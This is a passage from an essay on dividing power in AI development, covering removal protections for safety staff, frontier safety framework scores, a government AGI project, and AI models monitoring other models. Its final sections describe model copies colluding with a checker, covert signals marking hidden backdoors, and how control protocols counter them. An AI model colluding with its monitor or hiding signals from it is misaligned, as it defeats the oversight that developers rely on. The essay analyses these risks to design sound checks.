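People in these posts also need some protection from dismissal, as the example of the inspectors general showed. European data protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management, and forbids employers to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The Basel Committee's principles for banks are less strict. They say that only the board or its risk committee should approve the removal of a chief risk officer, and that the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The banking rule seems to suit AI companies better, because it lets a board remove someone incompetent but makes it embarrassing to remove someone for raising an awkward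 problem. However, it depends on a supervisor willing to ask questions, which most AI developers lack. It would also have to cover more than the chief, because the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October did not hold leadership positions.

### What the published safety frameworks promise

Companies describe some of these arrangements in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The governance criteria cover matters such as who makes the decisions, who may challenge them and who audits the result.

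The overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52%. So the companies could have improved a lot by copying each other, but nearly half of what safety-critical industries would expect appeared in no company's framework. Almost none of the companies gave a number for how much risk they would tolerate, or said what capabilities would make them pause development.

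That second gap matters for any division of power because an auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to pause at a certain point, but has little to check in a promise to take risks seriously. Without a stated limit, a disagreement between a safety team and a product team also comes down to opinion, and the product team usually has more money and staff.

The scores grade only the written frameworks, so a company that ignores a detailed framework would outscore a careful company with a vague one. Some companies have also revised their frameworks since they were scored. The standard may also be too strict in places. A nuclear operator can use decades of records to estimate the chance that a pipe will fail, but nobody has such records for an AI system that deceives its developers. Still, a rough number with its uncertainty stated would give a board something to compare with next year's.

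### One government-backed project

Some people think AI development should stop relying on competing companies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case that June in *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to eventually take over the work for security reasons. He also thought a military chain of command and the constitution would restrain the people in charge better than anything inside a start-up could.

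A single project would have no competitors to race against, so it could slow down, but it would also lose several checks that competition provides. Nobody else could test its models with comparable knowledge. Its staff would have nowhere similar to go, so a threat to quit like the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023 would carry little weight. That would help a reckless director as much as it would help a board trying to remove one. The project's designers would therefore have to build in the missing checks. The obvious candidates are a board whose decisions bind the director, an auditor and a separate team that monitors risk.

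A project can ignore a board that only advises it, and a board that a single government dominates may do whatever that government wants. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, suggested learning from Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite communications system. Its members voted according to their investment, and the United States at first held a majority. Under the permanent agreements of 1971, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, so even the largest needed other members' support. The same rule in an AI project would let the leading country usually set the direction, but its partners could jointly block something they all thought dangerous.

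Auditors are useful only if secrecy does not keep them out. In 1943 investigators for a Senate committee on war spending, led by Harry Truman, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked Truman to leave it alone, and he agreed. The plant was making plutonium, and Truman learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. The war was a good reason for secrecy, but an AI project could claim the same reason for as long as it had a foreign rival. The remedy is to name in law, before the project starts, a few legislators and auditors with the right to see everything.

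The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which killed its seven crew members, offers the most useful lesson for the risk-monitoring team. Engineers had wanted images of possible damage to the shuttle's wing, but managers did not pursue them. The investigators concluded that the people responsible for the shuttle's schedule had too much influence over its safety standards. They recommended an independent technical authority with power over all exceptions to the requirements, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. A risk team in an AI project would also need funding that the director doesn't control, because the director could otherwise weaken the team by cutting its budget, even without overruling it.

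*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) concludes that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one place. American nuclear history gives this view some support. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained for years that promotion came first. Congress split the agency only in 1974, creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate safety. So a government can correct a body that checks itself, but in this case it took 20 years. Since *Slaughter*, an American project would have a further weakness, because a president who disliked the findings of an executive-branch overseer could probably dismiss its leaders.

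Neither side has a close precedent. The Manhattan Project needed tens of thousands of workers to build its weapon, and any of them might have refused to work or revealed the project. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI systems able to do such work would free leaders from needing many people's cooperation, removing a check that existed without being written into any constitution. A board whose decisions are binding would then be one of the few places where someone could still refuse, though its information would increasingly come from AI.

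### AI systems that check other AI systems

AI already does much of the checking at AI companies. Models review code that other models wrote, read transcripts for signs of bad behaviour and grade test results, because there is too much material for people to read. The cheapest checker is another copy of the model that did the work, which is an extreme case of overlapping personnel. An official who holds two posts may think differently on a different day or have learned something new in the second office, but two copies of a model have identical training and differ only in their instructions, what each has seen during the task and a little randomness.

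The randomness helps catch careless slips but not shared blind spots, which are another common cause of failure. Suppose a model misses 20% of the flaws in some code, half of them because it always overlooks that kind of flaw and half by chance. Two copies together miss about 11%, and ten copies still miss 10%.

Using a model from another developer helps with this less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

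Agreement on the same wrong answer is dangerous because a checker that reaches a different wrong answer will still object, which will prompt someone to investigate. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they had different makers and designs. Their developers train them on much of the same text, and perhaps on each other's outputs, so they may be learning the same mistakes as well as the same skills.

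*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. When a model graded others' answers, it also favoured models whose errors resembled its own, even after the study controlled for how good those models were. This is worse than failing to notice shared errors, because the grader rewards them.

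Both studies used models from early 2025 or before and relied mostly on exam-style questions with known answers, so their numbers may not apply to today's models reviewing a month's worth of research. The trend is still a concern, because it means that checkers become less independent as the work they check becomes harder for people to judge.

These figures mean that a weaker checker can be better than a stronger one. Suppose a model leaves a serious flaw in 10% of its work. A copy of the model is just as good at catching flaws in general, but it notices only 18% of the flaws the author leaves because it shares most of the author's blind spots. Serious flaws then remain in 8.2% of the work. A weaker model with a different background catches 65% of flaws in others' work, but only about 58% of this author's because a few of their blind spots overlap. Using it leaves flaws in about 4.2% of the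 work, roughly half as much, even though the copy would score higher on a benchmark.

Copies may share errors by accident, but a copy might also deliberately let a bad action through, as a colluding inspector would. It would need no bribe, since the two copies have the same goals. Separating copies also does less to prevent collusion than separating inspectors, because each copy can predict what the other would do by considering what it would do itself. The copies may also find a way to communicate, as OpenAI's test agents did.

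In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) tested ways to get useful checking from a model that its developers do not trust. GPT-4 wrote solutions to programming problems, sometimes hiding a backdoor in them, and another copy of GPT-4 judged how suspicious each solution looked. The first copy might mark its backdoors with a signal, such as an odd variable name, so that the second would know to ignore them. The researchers had a weaker model that they trusted rewrite the code first to remove possible signals, and paid people to look closely at a small number of the most suspicious solutions. A company can also plant backdoors to see whether the checker reports them. A checker that misses these is either incompetent or dishonest, and the company should replace it in both cases. The test fails only if the model can tell the planted flaws from the real ones, which becomes more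 likely as models get better at recognising tests.

Some of the best checks on an AI system don't use AI. A program that verifies mathematical proofs accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, whoever wrote it. A log on a separate machine records which files an agent opened, and a network with no outside connection keeps even a clever agent from reaching outside systems. These tools don't share the model's training or aims, and no copy of the model can persuade them to make an exception. They can't judge whether a research plan is wise, but a developer that uses them wherever they apply can save its few independent human reviewers for questions that require judgment.
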